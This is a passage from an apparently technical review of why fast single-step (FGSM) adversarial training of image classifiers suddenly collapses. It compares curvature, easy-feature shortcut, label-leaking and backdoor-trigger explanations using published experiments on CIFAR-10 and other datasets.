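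They credited the shorter length instead. The error of a straight-line approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, and they confirmed on trained networks that this error depended heavily on length even when the largest change to any value stayed at ε. For a random start with step α, they derived an upper bound on the expected length:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

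With ε = 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, the second square root is about 7.1/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. With early stopping, the two reached similar accuracy under PGD, 45.35% and 45.60%.

The formula also fits the collapse of Wong and colleagues' random-start run with a step of 16/255. That step is twice the budget, so clipping sets every value of the perturbation to plus or minus the budget, whatever the random start was. The perturbation is then exactly as long as plain FGSM's.

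Perturbation length doesn't explain some results. On SVHN at 8/255, the random start shortens the perturbations as much as on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still got 0.00%. In their single ImageNet runs at 6/255, only the random-start network collapsed.

The strongest evidence that perturbation length alone can't explain the failure comes from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who kept the random start but left out the clipping. With a step equal to the budget of 8/255, the typical change to an input value is then about 9.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. Accuracy under PGD still rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training avoided collapse up to 11/255 instead of 8/255. N-FGSM, the method in *Make Some Noise*, also leaves out the clipping. Shortening the perturbation does help, but a longer one that includes random noise can help more.

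### Harmful points inside the budget

Kim and colleagues looked in real networks for peaks like the one at 3/255 in the invented image at the start of this section. They called the stretch of the FGSM direction where the network mislabels the image a distorted interval. To measure how common these intervals are, they took the images that a network labels correctly both when clean and at the full FGSM perturbation, tested 100 points along the line between the two, and calculated the share of images mislabeled at any of those points.

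In a 200-epoch run with random-start FGSM at 8/255, the first distorted intervals appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy on training images under PGD-7 fell sharply. Between epochs 45 and 72 they disappeared and the network recovered its robustness. They then came back, and the network lost its robustness for good. Because robustness returned when the distortion disappeared, this run is stronger evidence of a link than a single collapse would be. Networks trained with two-step PGD never showed distortion.

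*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same shape in another FGSM-trained network. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) adds that images differ in how easily they cause it. In its experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by gradient norm, training at a given step size was more likely to collapse on the subsets with large gradients. For the subset on which training failed first, the loss peaked in the middle of the perturbation budget.

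If harmful points lie closer to the image, a multi-step attack should return smaller perturbations, and measuring them gives a warning of overfitting that takes little compute. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020), the average perturbation from a ten-step attack shrank as robustness fell. A two-step version showed the same change, although it fooled the network on only 16% of images.

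Kim and colleagues concluded that single-step training fails because of the perturbation's fixed length, not its direction. Their method tries several points along the FGSM direction for each image and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong, which prevented the collapse. To test whether smaller perturbations alone explained this, they recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and used it for every image in an ordinary random-start run. That run still collapsed, so the benefit seems to come from choosing the length separately for each image.

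Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's measurements make it harder to rule out the FGSM direction as a cause of the failure. They restarted a plain FGSM run just before its collapse and followed it for 784 batches. Robustness held for the first 140. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy dropped to zero and FGSM perturbations of every length became harmless. Short perturbations began to fool the network only later, and eventually those at about 20% of the full length did the most damage. In this run, the distorted interval therefore formed after the network had lost its robustness.

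The invented image therefore shows only the late stage. Earlier, every point along the FGSM direction can be harmless while PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step, turns toward harmful points off that line. This agrees with the fall in the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations. One-step DeepFool training also collapses without any distorted interval. Tramer and colleagues' more general claim, that training makes the attack weaker, covers all of these cases, while the claim about intervals does not.

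### Examples whose loss falls under attack

In the invented example, FGSM lowered the loss from 0.5 to 0.2, the opposite of what an attack is for. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call such cases abnormal adversarial examples. With a random start η, an example is abnormal when the loss after the gradient step is lower than the loss before it:

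$$L(x+\eta+\delta,\,y) < L(x+\eta,\,y)$$

They counted abnormal examples while training with random-start FGSM at 16/255. A few existed before the collapse, and the loss surface was visibly more bent around these than around normal examples. At the collapse in epoch 9, their number rose 19-fold, and by epoch 10 it was about 66 times the earlier level. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the count of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

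Lin and colleagues interpret this as a vicious circle in which a slightly bent loss surface produces a few abnormal examples, training on them bends the surface further, and more abnormal examples follow. As evidence of this order, they report that the perturbation's effect on the class scores grew 13-fold for abnormal examples at the collapse, and that the corresponding growth for normal examples came an epoch later.

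They also tried leaving abnormal examples out of training, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. This suggests that training on these examples speeds up the collapse but doesn't start it. A penalty that discourages the network from producing abnormal examples did prevent the collapse, and Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, still treats them as closely tied to its onset. They are only partly useful as an early sign, because the first few appear before the collapse but the steep rise in their number comes in the same batches as the loss of robustness.

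### What makes the network bend?

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli mapped the decision boundaries before and after the collapse in more detail than anyone before them, and concluded that its cause still needed more study. The main objection to this view is that it explains how FGSM fails once the loss surface has bent, but explains much less about why training bends it.

The degenerate solution that Tramer and colleagues identified is available from the first batch, yet FGSM training improves robustness for many epochs before it collapses. The existence of two solutions can't explain why training heads toward one and then abruptly moves to the other. Gradient alignment doesn't explain the switch either. It drops in the same epoch as robust accuracy, and saying that the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget is close to restating that one gradient is no longer enough to find the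 worst perturbation.

Defenders of this view can argue that bending must be a necessary step because GradAlign, which penalizes low gradient alignment, prevents the collapse. That is a fair argument, but something earlier in training could still cause the bending. The cycle that Lin and colleagues describe explains the speed of the collapse but takes the initial distortion as given. Even in the four-filter network, where the cause of the bending is clear, the analysis explains what the Laplace-like filter does to the gradient, not why training made the filter grow.

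Curvature explains why FGSM training is more likely to fail at larger budgets, since the loss has to stay nearly linear over a wider box. But the argument doesn't depend on what the images contain, so it doesn't obviously explain why training on house numbers fails at smaller budgets than training on CIFAR-10.

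## The view that easy features in the data offer a shortcut

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues look for the cause of the overfitting in the training images. They argue that image datasets contain easy features, which are patterns that predict the label well and that a network learns quickly. Many of these are non-robust, so an attacker can cancel or reverse them within the perturbation budget. Ordinary training uses them freely. Adversarial training normally prevents this, because a working attack cancels or reverses those features in every training image. If the attack stops working, the network can go back to the easy features and label its training images well without the harder, robust ones. On this view, the bent loss surface matters because it disables FGSM, which lets the network use the easy features again.

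This view is hard to test on unmodified CIFAR-10 because nobody has a list of the dataset's non-robust features or a way to remove one and leave the rest. The researchers therefore added an easy feature of their own and observed its effect on FGSM training.

### Adding an easy feature to the images

For each class y, they fixed one pattern v(y), the size of an image and with a largest entry of 1, and added it to every image of that class:

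$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The number β sets the strength of the pattern. Even at β = 8/255, a cat still looks like a cat. The patterns are linearly separable, so a linear classifier could tell the classes apart from the patterns alone.

The usefulness of such a pattern depends on its strength relative to the perturbation budget. In a simplified case with two classes, images of one class have βv added and images of the other have βv subtracted, where every entry of v is 1 or −1. A linear detector multiplies each of the 3,072 input values by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. At β = 8/255 the pattern contributes about 96 to this sum for the first class and −96 for the second. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 can take away at most 72, which leaves 24. If the images contained nothing but the pattern, the detector would still be right every time. But the photograph also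 affects the sum, and the attack succeeds whenever the photograph shifts it by more than 24 in the wrong direction. Without an attack, the shift would have to exceed 96 to cause an error, so the pattern can be an excellent clue on clean images and still be inadequate under attack.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, varying both β and the perturbation budget. The informative budgets are 4/255 and 6/255, where FGSM training on the original images does not collapse.

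| Pattern strength at ε = 4/255 or 6/255 | Role of the pattern | Outcome of FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Well below ε | The network makes almost no use of it | About the same as on the original images |
| Close to ε | Useful, but too weak to give robustness alone | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Far above ε | Enough to classify the images, even under attack | Accurate and robust |

The first and last rows are expected. An attack can easily reverse a pattern much weaker than its budget, so training on attacked images teaches the network to ignore the pattern. A pattern much stronger than the budget survives any attack. The middle row is surprising because adding a faint hint about the label, which should make the task easier, caused the collapse. The attack, network and photographs were the same as in runs that stayed robust.

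This is better evidence about cause than most of what supports the curvature view, because the researchers changed one thing and the failure appeared. They found the same effect with random patterns, with attacks that limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel, and on other datasets. On ImageNet-100, one network even appeared more robust under the PGD attack used to test it than it was.

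### What the networks had learned

To see which features the networks relied on, the researchers set β to 8/255 and ε to 6/255, a combination at which FGSM training collapses, and trained networks with ordinary training, FGSM and PGD. They tested each network on the original test photographs, on the same photographs with patterns added as in training, and on photographs carrying the pattern of a wrong class, such as a cat with the pattern for lorries. A network will call that cat picture a lorry if it relies on the pattern and a cat if it relies on the photograph.

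Ordinary training produced a network that relied on the pattern. It labelled images with matching patterns almost perfectly, did poorly on the original photographs and failed when the patterns indicated the wrong class. The photographs still contained everything that a CIFAR-10 classifier normally learns from, but the network could label the training images largely without it.

The PGD-trained network used both the photograph and the pattern. It could classify the original photographs, and its accuracy rose when the pattern agreed with the photograph and fell when it didn't. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since neither clue is reliable enough under attack for a network to use alone.

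The network trained with FGSM at first behaved like one trained with PGD, but by the end it behaved like one given ordinary training. In the early epochs it learned from both the photographs and the patterns. At the collapse it switched to relying on the patterns, so its accuracy rose on images with matching patterns and dropped on images with mismatched ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call this a learning shortcut. The test shows which features decide the label, but the network may still hold information about the photographs that it no longer uses. A linear probe on the penultimate-layer features could test for this.

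Work on "unlearnable" images offers an independent check on the result for ordinary training. People who don't want others to train on their pictures can add small perturbations linked to the labels, and a network trained on the altered pictures learns little else. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that carried one such pattern per class. Its accuracy on clean test images was 17.50% with patterns of size 4/255 and 9.85%, no better than guessing, with patterns of size 8/255. Adversarial training on the same altered images gave 86.95% and 86.32%. So faint class patterns crowd out the photograph in ordinary training, and adversarial training with a working attack prevents this.

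Zhao and colleagues go further and describe catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of the same failure. Their evidence is that a penalty on outlying weights, which they designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, also restores accuracy on the altered images to 86.71% at 4/255. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57%, so the similarity holds at best for weak patterns.

Some evidence from unaltered images also fits this view. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measured how far a network's scores for different classes draw on the same features by comparing each feature's contributions to those scores. During FGSM training, the measure dropped to 2.1 after the collapse, and the paper concludes that the network had almost completely forgotten the features that classes share. This is consistent with a switch to a different set of features, but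 it doesn't show that the new ones were easier.

### From easy features to a broken attack

The proposed explanation for why an easy feature breaks FGSM begins with the need to combine features. On the edited images, a robust network can't rely on the pattern alone, but it does better using the pattern than ignoring it. In the two-class example, how far the network should rely on the sum depends on what the photograph contributes to it, which differs from image to image. A linear rule can't make this adjustment because it gives every image the same weights. A network that does make it has a gradient that changes with the image, so its loss surface is curved.

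The researchers therefore tracked curvature, the rate at which the loss gradient changes near an image, during training on the edited data. Curvature rose early under both FGSM and PGD training, as expected if both networks were learning to combine the two kinds of feature. PGD could still find harmful perturbations on a moderately curved loss surface, and training on them then limited the curvature. FGSM could not find them, and its network finished with a curvature about 100 times that of the PGD-trained network.

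The FGSM perturbations changed at the same time. Before the collapse they aligned with the injected patterns, because the quickest way to raise the loss is to push against the pattern the network is using. Afterwards they lost this alignment, so the training images kept their patterns more or less intact and nothing in the training loss penalised reliance on them. By this last stage, the robustness constraint has in effect vanished, and single-step training is close to ordinary training on slightly noisy images.

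A similar change occurs without injected patterns. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 16/255 using FGSM with a random start, and measured how much the gradient signs differed between classes. At epoch 5, when the network was still robust, the perturbations for different classes formed clearly separate groups. By epoch 20, after the collapse, the groups overlapped and the measured distance between them was 0. Pan also concludes that the attack does nothing after the collapse and that the network trains on effectively clean data, but disputes that an easier solution draws the network there, because the training loss does not improve.

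Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a control to test the first link, that combining overlapping features bends the loss surface. Before adding the patterns, they removed each photograph's component in the directions of the patterns, which made photographs and patterns orthogonal. If the link holds, FGSM training on these images should succeed. It succeeded at the same β and ε that had caused the collapse, and the curvature did not increase sharply.

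In the control, the photograph contributes nothing to the detector's sum, so an attacker can lower the sum from 96 only to 24, and the detector is right on every image. The pattern has become a robust feature that works without the photograph. The control removes the need to combine features, but it also turns a hard task into one that a linear classifier can solve under attack. The result matches what the chain predicts, but it doesn't show whether the trouble came from combining features in particular or from the general difficulty of the task.

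Read this way, the data view is compatible with the curvature view and adds a missing earlier step to it. It could also explain why training fails at smaller perturbation budgets on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs, if the house numbers have easier non-robust features. This is only a possibility, because there is no agreed way to measure how easy a real dataset's features are.

### Does it hold for ordinary photographs?

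The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from edited data. FGSM training on unedited CIFAR-10 also collapses at 8/255, and showing that an artificial feature can induce a collapse at 6/255 doesn't show that a natural feature causes this one. The injected features also differ from real non-robust features in an important way, since they are identical across all images of a class.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reply that natural features can't be switched on and off, so controlled edits are the practical way to show that features can cause the failure at all. They also argue that the induced collapse resembles the natural one, with the same abrupt loss of robustness and the same change in the FGSM perturbations. This resemblance is fairly weak evidence that the two share a cause, because anything that curves the loss surface would probably produce both effects.

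Their more direct experiment removed something from the photographs instead of adding something. They passed CIFAR-10 through a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and gradual changes of colour and discards fine detail. FGSM training at 8/255 then gave 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% on the unfiltered images. So fine detail contributes to the collapse at this standard budget, and a network can be robust without it. At 16/255, however, FGSM training on the filtered images still ended at 0.0%.

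*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) gave a reason to suspect fine detail. It attributed catastrophic overfitting to aliasing, an error that occurs when a network shrinks its internal maps of the image by keeping only some of the values. Fine patterns can then reappear as false coarse ones. The paper proposed discarding the high frequencies before shrinking the maps, and reported that this avoided catastrophic overfitting. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this method also failed at 16/255.

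The failures at the larger budget are a problem for this view. Its defenders can say that coarse detail also contains easy non-robust features, which become harmful once the budget is large enough. That may be true, but the same reply could explain almost any negative result unless someone can identify the features beforehand. The success at 8/255 is also ambiguous. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the damage came from an edge detector, and training on images without fine detail may be less likely to produce one. A supporter of the curvature view could therefore accept the low-pass result without accepting that the network was learning an easier feature.

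Masking also helps, though it's hard to describe as removing fine detail, because the masks' sharp edges add high frequencies. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* hid a random subset of each image's pixels during FGSM training. Hiding 10% or 20% delayed the collapse until nearly the end of the run, and keeping the same mask for each image throughout was enough to stabilise training. Masking may interfere with easy features that are spread over many pixels, but it also changes the attack and makes the images harder to classify, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

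In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found that the number of training images the network labels with high confidence surges at the collapse. The surge included the clean versions of images, which the network is never trained on. They then excluded from the weight updates every image whose clean loss was below a threshold. In random-start FGSM training at 8/255, this raised final accuracy under PGD-20 from 0.00% to 47.09% on CIFAR-10.

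This is only a weak version of the test on natural data that the injected-feature experiments lack, with easy images standing in for easy features. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 17.10%, so most of the apparent robustness was not real. The loss threshold below which training skipped an image was also too high. For CIFAR-10 it was 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14 for the true class, when guessing gives 0.10. For CIFAR-100 it was 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, the same as guessing. Training therefore skipped any image on which the network did noticeably better than chance, a much larger group than the easy ones.

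A second version of their method kept those images and repeatedly altered them with standard image transformations. With RandAugment transformations, it reached 42.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 21.38% on CIFAR-100, while RandAugment applied in the usual way ended at 0.00% on both. These results show real robustness and suggest that weakening the network's reliance on familiar images helps. With AugMix transformations, the method worked on CIFAR-10 but ended at 0.00% on CIFAR-100.

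### Is the network really back to ordinary training?

If the last step in this explanation is right, clean accuracy should rise towards the level of ordinary training after the collapse in robustness. In several runs it does. Pan measured a rise from 73% to 80% within 100 batches. In Zhao and colleagues' run at 16/255, clean accuracy was 54.69% at the most robust checkpoint and 80.80% at the end. But *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy on the clean training images collapsed just as accuracy on the perturbed ones jumped. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Many networks rescale their activations using averages collected during training. Pan re-estimated these averages before every test, and without this step the effects in that study disappear.

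Even where clean accuracy rises, it stops well short of the 95% that Shafahi and colleagues got from ordinary training on CIFAR-10. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) use this gap to dispute the view that the perturbations are meaningless after the collapse, which they attribute to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, among others. They argue that if the network handled FGSM images just as it handles clean ones, it should do well on clean images, and at 16/255 in particular it does not. The argument isn't decisive, because training on images with noise of that size should lower clean accuracy somewhat, but the noise would have to account for a large gap.

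*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* describes the collapsed network as fundamentally different from an ordinary non-robust model. In one of the paper's experiments, plain FGSM training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network lost and recovered its robustness several times and ended the run robust. If it had abandoned its robust features in a collapse, it would have needed longer to relearn them, so it seems to keep at least some of what it learned from the photographs.

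*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) keeps the idea of a shortcut but ties it to certain large weights in the network, which let it resist single-step attacks without learning to be robust. Work by He and colleagues also keeps the shortcut, but places it in the perturbations rather than the photographs. They argue that the perturbations still carry information after the collapse, and that the network has learned to use it.

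## The view that the network reads the label from the perturbation

FGSM uses the true label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation may contain a trace of that label. A network that learns to recognise the trace can classify the perturbed image while relying little on the original image. On this view, catastrophic overfitting happens when the network starts to do this, which explains why accuracy against FGSM jumps. PGD perturbations don't contain the same trace, so the network has no defence against them.

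### Label leaking

The idea dates to 2016, when *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reported an ImageNet network that was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. The paper defines an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. It suggests that this happens because a one-step attack applies a simple, predictable transformation that the network can learn to recognise.

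The paper also compared networks trained on different one-step perturbations. Each training batch mixed clean and perturbed images, and the test attack was always FGSM at 8/255.

| Class used to compute the training perturbations | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| True label (FGSM) | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| Class the network predicts | 76.4% | 40.9% |
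| Random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

Only the network trained with the true label was clearly more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. For the networks trained with a random or least likely class, FGSM made almost no difference. The predicted-class row is harder to explain, because the predicted class is the true one for most images.

This is good evidence that a network can pick up the label from its training perturbations, but removing the label didn't make the networks robust. Under an iterative attack at 8/255, a network trained on perturbations computed from the least likely class kept 3.0% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Tramer and colleagues found masked gradients in a network of the same kind. Single-step training can therefore make FGSM ineffective without leaking the true label, which counts against label decoding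 as a general cause of the failure.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack didn't use the true label, and treats it as a natural result of adversarial training. The paper compared the loss gradient at a clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. Over a range of small budgets, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated, and moving in the FGSM direction lowered the loss. This explains the extra accuracy by the curvature of the loss alone, without the network reading the label from the perturbation.

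*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found no label leaking with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. But when He and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with multi-step attacks at 16/255, adding steps didn't prevent catastrophic overfitting if each step was 12/255 or larger. With steps that large, the final perturbation depends mostly on the last few gradients, which may make it nearly as predictable as FGSM's.

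### Data-information and self-information

He and colleagues divide the contents of a perturbation into two parts. Data-information comes from the image, and self-information comes from the network's weights. They count the label with self-information because it determines which of the last layer's weights affect the gradient. In the notation used earlier for features h, templates $w_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the penultimate layer is

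$$\nabla_h L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y$$

The backward pass multiplies this vector by a matrix that depends on the image and the earlier layers, and FGSM keeps only the signs. The label $y$ enters only through $w_y$.

They argue that adversarial training needs both parts of the perturbation. If a perturbation depended only on the weights, every image would get the same one, and the network might learn to resist only that pattern. If it depended only on the image, it would not target the network's particular weaknesses, and training would protect only against attackers who can't see the weights. The network overfits when the self-information is strong enough for it to classify by that alone.

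For the three-pixel linear classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the FGSM perturbation alone identifies the class. FGSM adds (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) to every image of the positive class and (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) to every image of the other class. The linear classifier can't use this pattern to classify better, because the pattern always moves the score 0.35 in the wrong direction.

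Adding one unit can change this. Suppose the unit computes the match m = −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ and adds 10 × (m − 0.2) to the score whenever m exceeds 0.2. The image (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) has a score of 0.2 and a match of 0, so the unit is off and the gradient keeps its old signs. FGSM moves the image to (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), where the match is 0.3. The linear part of the score falls to −0.15, but the unit adds 1.0, so the total is 0.85 and the network is more confident in the right class than it was on the clean image. At 60% of the full perturbation, the match is only 0.18, so the unit is still off and the network misclassifies the image with a score of −0.01.

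Decoding therefore requires the bent loss surface that the curvature view describes, where the loss rises and then falls before the full step. The decoding view adds that training produces this bend because it lets the network identify the class.

### The random-label test

He and colleagues tested whether a network reads the label from the perturbation. They gave every image a random label, perturbed the image with FGSM using that label, and counted how often the network predicted the label. If the perturbation is just noise, the network will mostly predict the true class, which matches a random label about 10% of the time. If FGSM still works as an attack, the match rate will be lower, because the attack makes the random label less likely. A rate well above 10% means the network is reading the label from the perturbation.

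The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM for 100 epochs. At 8/255 it collapsed at epoch 23, and the match rate eventually reached about 40%. At 16/255 it collapsed at epoch 10, and the rate passed 90%. These figures are for training images, and the test figures were similar. If the network either follows the perturbation or ignores it completely on each image, a rate of 40% means it follows the perturbation on about a third of images, and 90% means it does so on about nine in ten.

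A related experiment used one test image and a network trained at 16/255. It computed a perturbation for each of the ten classes and gradually increased its size. Small perturbations fooled the network, but near the full budget, each perturbation pushed the network towards the class used to compute it. The example with the extra unit behaves the same way.

The collapsed network at 8/255 had 75.9% accuracy on clean images and 99.3% on FGSM images, so the perturbations corrected nearly all of its mistakes. Removing a single channel from the first layer cut the FGSM accuracy to 13.0%. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) links catastrophic overfitting to a loss of attack strength that it calls label flipping, and finds a strong connection with adversarial examples built from images that the network misclassifies when clean. A leaked label would matter most on those images, because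 the network gets them wrong without it.

He and colleagues suggest that this process, which they call self-fitting, could be a primary cause of the collapse. The timing leaves other explanations possible, because the match rate rose gradually as training continued, whereas Pan found that robustness can disappear within about 75 batches. Much of the decoding ability therefore seems to develop after the network has lost its robustness. The test used one checkpoint per epoch, so it can't show whether the network had begun to decode labels before the collapse.

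### Perturbations as hidden triggers

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack. In a typical backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and labels those images with a chosen class. The network then behaves normally on ordinary images but predicts the chosen class whenever the trigger is present. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a similar trigger for each class, shared by all images in that class, even though single-step training has no outside attacker.

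To test this, they keep a running average $m_t$ of the perturbation directions s for each class t, and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$m_t \leftarrow 0.9\, m_t + 0.1\, \mathbb{E}_{y=t}[s], \qquad L_{\mathrm{aux}} = -\alpha\, \lVert s - m_t \rVert_2$$

The penalty has a minus sign, so training lowers the loss by moving each perturbation away from its class average. If the network relies on a trigger shared by the whole class, the penalty should make that trigger unusable. The table gives results at the end of training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. FGSM-MEP is a single-step method that starts each perturbation from an average of perturbations from earlier epochs.

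| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The same with the penalty | 73.34% | 44.15% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| FGSM-MEP | 88.07% | 80.03% | 3.74% | 0.08% |
| The same with the penalty | 59.69% | 42.02% | 30.99% | 22.19% |

The penalty also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and in a second network. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the triggers exist, but the penalty makes the perturbations within a class more varied and constrains the network's input gradients, and either effect might prevent the collapse even if there are no triggers. It's also unclear how the penalty changes the weights, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero and passes back no gradient unless training uses a smooth substitute. The published equations don't include one.

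They also borrowed a remedy from backdoor defence, training the network on clean images for one epoch after a collapse. All three random-start runs collapsed when this epoch updated only the first few layers, but all three ended robust when it updated all the weights, averaging 21.75% accuracy under PGD-50. They warn, however, that the benefit is short-lived and that the collapse tends to return.

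Both the recovery and the relapse fit the trigger account. Clean images contain no perturbations, so an epoch on them can weaken the network's response to the trigger. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker's pattern is fixed, and clean training can remove its effect permanently. Single-step training instead computes new perturbations from the current weights in every batch, so a trigger can form again. The curvature view can also explain both. Any change to the weights that makes FGSM effective again would restore useful training, but nothing would prevent the loss surface from curving again.

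### Removing the label information

If the hint is the problem, a training method could try to remove it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan et al., 2025) does this with a method called LIET. It builds on the finding that, after a collapse, label information from certain samples transfers to other images and makes the network much more likely to predict the intended label.

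A uniform grey image contains no object, so its FGSM perturbation for a given class reflects mostly the weights and the label, which is close to pure self-information. LIET computes one such perturbation per class and refreshes it regularly during training. To attack a training image, it randomly adds or subtracts the perturbation for the image's class, computes the FGSM gradient at this shifted point, and applies the resulting perturbation to the original image. The shift should leave less label information in the resulting perturbation, and the random sign makes what remains harder to predict. LIET also smooths the training labels and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

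The grey-image experiment suggests that the perturbation budget affects whether perturbations transfer between images. In networks trained with plain FGSM until they collapsed, the grey image's perturbation dominated the prediction on other images 44% of the time at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 27 points over five seeds. At 8/255 it did so 10.5% of the time, about chance for ten classes. He and colleagues' 40% match rate at 8/255 came from perturbations computed on each image itself. Together, the two results suggest that a collapsed network can read labels at both budgets, but that at 8/255 the pattern encoding the label depends on the image and doesn't transfer.

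LIET's robustness follows a similar pattern. In Pan's comparison at 8/255, LIET has 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as NuAT (50.10%) and FGSM-PGI (49.89%), which constrain the network's outputs without targeting label information. In LIET's own experiments at 16/255, those two methods fell to about 0.1% while LIET kept 25.22%, as I would expect if label information mattered more at larger budgets. But N-FGSM, which relies on added noise, still had 22.50%, so targeting label information isn't necessary to avoid such a drop. LIET's output penalty and label smoothing may also account for part of its advantage.

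### Noise or signal?

The random-label test seems to contradict both Pan's conclusion that the attack does nothing after the collapse and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' claim that the perturbations' directions are meaningless. Part of the disagreement is over the word "meaningless", which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use to mean that the perturbations no longer line up with the injected patterns. Those patterns were broad and smooth, while the perturbations had shifted towards fine detail. A code for the label written in fine detail would also look like noise and overlap little with broad patterns.

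Zhao and colleagues' plots challenge this view more directly, because the classes overlap in them, and perturbations that carried the label ought to differ by class. For FGSM-MEP, Zhao and colleagues say that the shared triggers contribute "only marginally". They also found that perturbations within a class resembled one another less in FGSM training than in PGD training, the opposite of what a strong shared trigger should produce.

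A weak trigger could still be readable without showing up in such plots. Suppose each class has its own random template of 3,072 signs, and each value of a perturbation independently agrees with the template 55% of the time. A detector that scores agreements minus disagreements gets about 307 on average for the right class, with a standard deviation of about 55, so it will almost never mistake the class. But two perturbations from the same class agree with each other in only 50.5% of positions. Their score averages about 31, well within one standard deviation of zero, so a plot that groups perturbations by similarity would separate the classes poorly. Real perturbation values aren't independent, which makes detection harder, but overlapping groups don't rule out a usable label.

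Accuracy is a more useful test, because harmless noise should leave FGSM accuracy close to clean accuracy or slightly below it, while a hint about the label should raise it above. He and colleagues' network at 8/255 gained 23 points from the perturbations. Zhao and colleagues' random-start network at 16/255 lost four points on CIFAR-10, but the same method gained eight on CIFAR-100, from 39.40% to 47.41%. The perturbations in Pan's run at 8/255 may also contain some hint of the label. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, compared with 80% on clean images just after the collapse, though the two figures may come from different moments.

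Budget explains only part of the disagreement. In experiments that changed only the budget, the signal was much stronger at 16/255 than at 8/255, yet He and colleagues found a strong signal at 8/255 while Zhao and colleagues found overlapping perturbations at 16/255. Their training recipes also differed. To make the collapse reproducible, He and colleagues used no random start and turned off weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Both choices could make a code easier to learn, the first by making the perturbations more predictable and the second by letting a few weights grow large.

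Another possible explanation is that the perturbations are close to noise at the moment of collapse and become a signal as the network learns to exploit them. Pan's detailed measurements cover the batches around the collapse, while the match rate in the random-label test rose over many later epochs. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch run, FGSM perturbations also became harmless first.

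Researchers could separate these explanations by running the random-label test every 25 batches, before and long after the collapse, at both budgets and with each group's training recipe. If decoding causes the failure, the match rate should climb above 10% before PGD accuracy falls. If it climbs only afterwards, decoding is a consequence of the failure. A rate that stays near 10% throughout would support the noise view for that recipe.

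A second experiment would use perturbations that push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. A network that decoded this class perfectly could rule out only one of the ten classes, so it would guess the true label correctly one time in nine. If CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 still collapsed under this attack, decoding the true label could not be the cause. The ImageNet results make such a collapse plausible but don't settle the question, because the least likely class used there depends on the image and may reveal something about the true label.

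## The view that the weights drift where the training loss is flat

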